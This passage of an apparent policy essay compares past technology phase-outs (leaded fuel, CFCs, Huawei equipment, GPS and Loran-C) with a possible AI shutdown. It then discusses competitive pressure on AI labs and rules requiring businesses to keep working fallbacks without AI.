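### What happened with other technologies

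People have removed some technologies that were in use almost everywhere. In the early 1970s nearly all petrol in the United States contained lead, which stopped engines from knocking. Refiners could prevent knocking in other ways, but those cost more. From the mid-1970s most new American cars needed unleaded petrol, while older cars went on using leaded. The government didn't ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021.

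Most small piston-engined planes in the United States were still burning leaded fuel in the mid-2020s. They use a tiny fraction of the fuel that cars do, so lead was much less important to the economy in aviation than it had been on the roads. But high-performance aircraft engines need very high-octane fuel, and for decades no approved unleaded fuel suited all of them.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam when countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Manufacturers of asthma inhalers got exemptions because patients did not yet have a good alternative. The treaty limited production and trade, so people could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out. In this respect, it was more like a halt to training new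 AI models than a shutdown of existing ones.

CFC makers could have had substitutes ready sooner. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and increased it again in 1986 as an agreement came closer. Whether a substitute exists may therefore depend on whether companies expect to need one. If AI companies and their customers expected a shutdown law, they would have more reason to pay for fallbacks.

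The removal of Chinese telecoms equipment from US networks shows that a good substitute isn't enough if nobody has the money to install it. In 2020 Congress decided that carriers should replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which it considered a security risk. The largest American carriers didn't rely on this equipment, and companies such as Ericsson and Nokia sold alternatives. But the small rural carriers that used it couldn't afford to rebuild their networks. The Federal Communications Commission first estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion, and later approved claims of almost $5 billion. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion and didn't fund the rest until December 2024, when most of the carriers still hadn't finished.

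Satellite navigation would be much harder to give up. It guides ships and planes, and its timing signals keep phone networks synchronised. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International, for the US government's standards agency, estimated that losing GPS would cost the American private sector about $1 billion a day. That was less than 2% of the country's daily output.

The damage from losing GPS also depends heavily on which alternatives are available. In April 2024 the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month, because interference kept blocking the GPS signals that its pilots needed to land there. Planes kept flying to most other airports in the region, which had alternative landing aids. Flights to Tartu resumed once the airport had a landing procedure that didn't use GPS.

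| Technology | How widely people used it | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol for cars | Almost every car | Available at a higher price | Gone worldwide by 2021 |
| Leaded aviation fuel | Small planes only | None that suited every engine for decades | Still in wide use in the US in the mid-2020s |
| CFCs | Cooling, foam, sprays | Available for most uses within a few years | Production almost ended by 2010 |
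| Huawei and ZTE equipment in the US | Mainly small rural carriers | Available, but carriers needed public money | Years late |
| Satellite navigation | Transport, phones, farming and much else | Partial | Nobody has tried to remove it |

The availability of substitutes explains these results better than depth of integration. The two uses of lead are the clearest comparison, because the chemical was the same and the far larger use disappeared first. But these are only a few cases, and they differed in other ways. Lead in car fuel, for example, harmed many more people, which gave governments a stronger reason to act. Integration also matters in its own right, because replacing a technology in a billion places takes more time and money than in a thousand.

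Phasing out one AI model is most like replacing leaded petrol, since other models can do nearly the same job. Turning off all AI would be more like losing satellite navigation, because there would be some good local fallbacks but many gaps. The phase-outs of lead and CFCs also took years, so they are evidence about planned removal. In an emergency, a substitute helps only if it is already in place, as it was at the airports near Tartu.

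### Competition and the cost of being ready

Companies that skip fallbacks can undercut those that pay for them, and AI developers face the same problem when they consider slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom".

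Fallbacks can disappear even without competition. In 2010 the US Coast Guard turned off Loran-C, a network of ground transmitters that ships and planes could use to find their position without satellites, saving about $36 million a year. RTI's estimate implies that one day without GPS would cost more than running Loran-C for 27 years. The old network was much less accurate than GPS and would have prevented only some of that loss, but the comparison shows how easily an agency with a tight budget can give up an inexpensive backup for a failure that has never happened.

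Amodei hopes that companies will also copy one another's good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he thinks this makes those companies more interested in the policy. This might work less well for fallbacks that let a company run without AI, because a bank's customers, for example, can't easily see whether it has one and may never find out.

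Rules requiring fallbacks from every company would be more reliable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, has called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" for AI developers instead of one-off decisions to slow down (Fortune, 2026). European banks' experience suggests that verification matters more than the wording of the rule. A supervisor learns more by making a bank work without its AI for a day, unannounced, than by reading its exit plan. As AI improves, the spare staff needed for a full fallback will cost more compared with using AI, and companies will press harder for exemptions. Regulators could respond by requiring fallbacks only for essential work, such as emergency care or payments.

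National rules can't remove the disadvantage for a company with foreign rivals, since a factory that has to keep spare staff may lose orders to one abroad that doesn't. But hospitals, power companies and water suppliers mostly serve people nearby, and a government can apply the same rule to any foreign bank that wants to do business in its territory. A country can therefore act alone to require fallbacks in many of the services where a shutdown could kill people.
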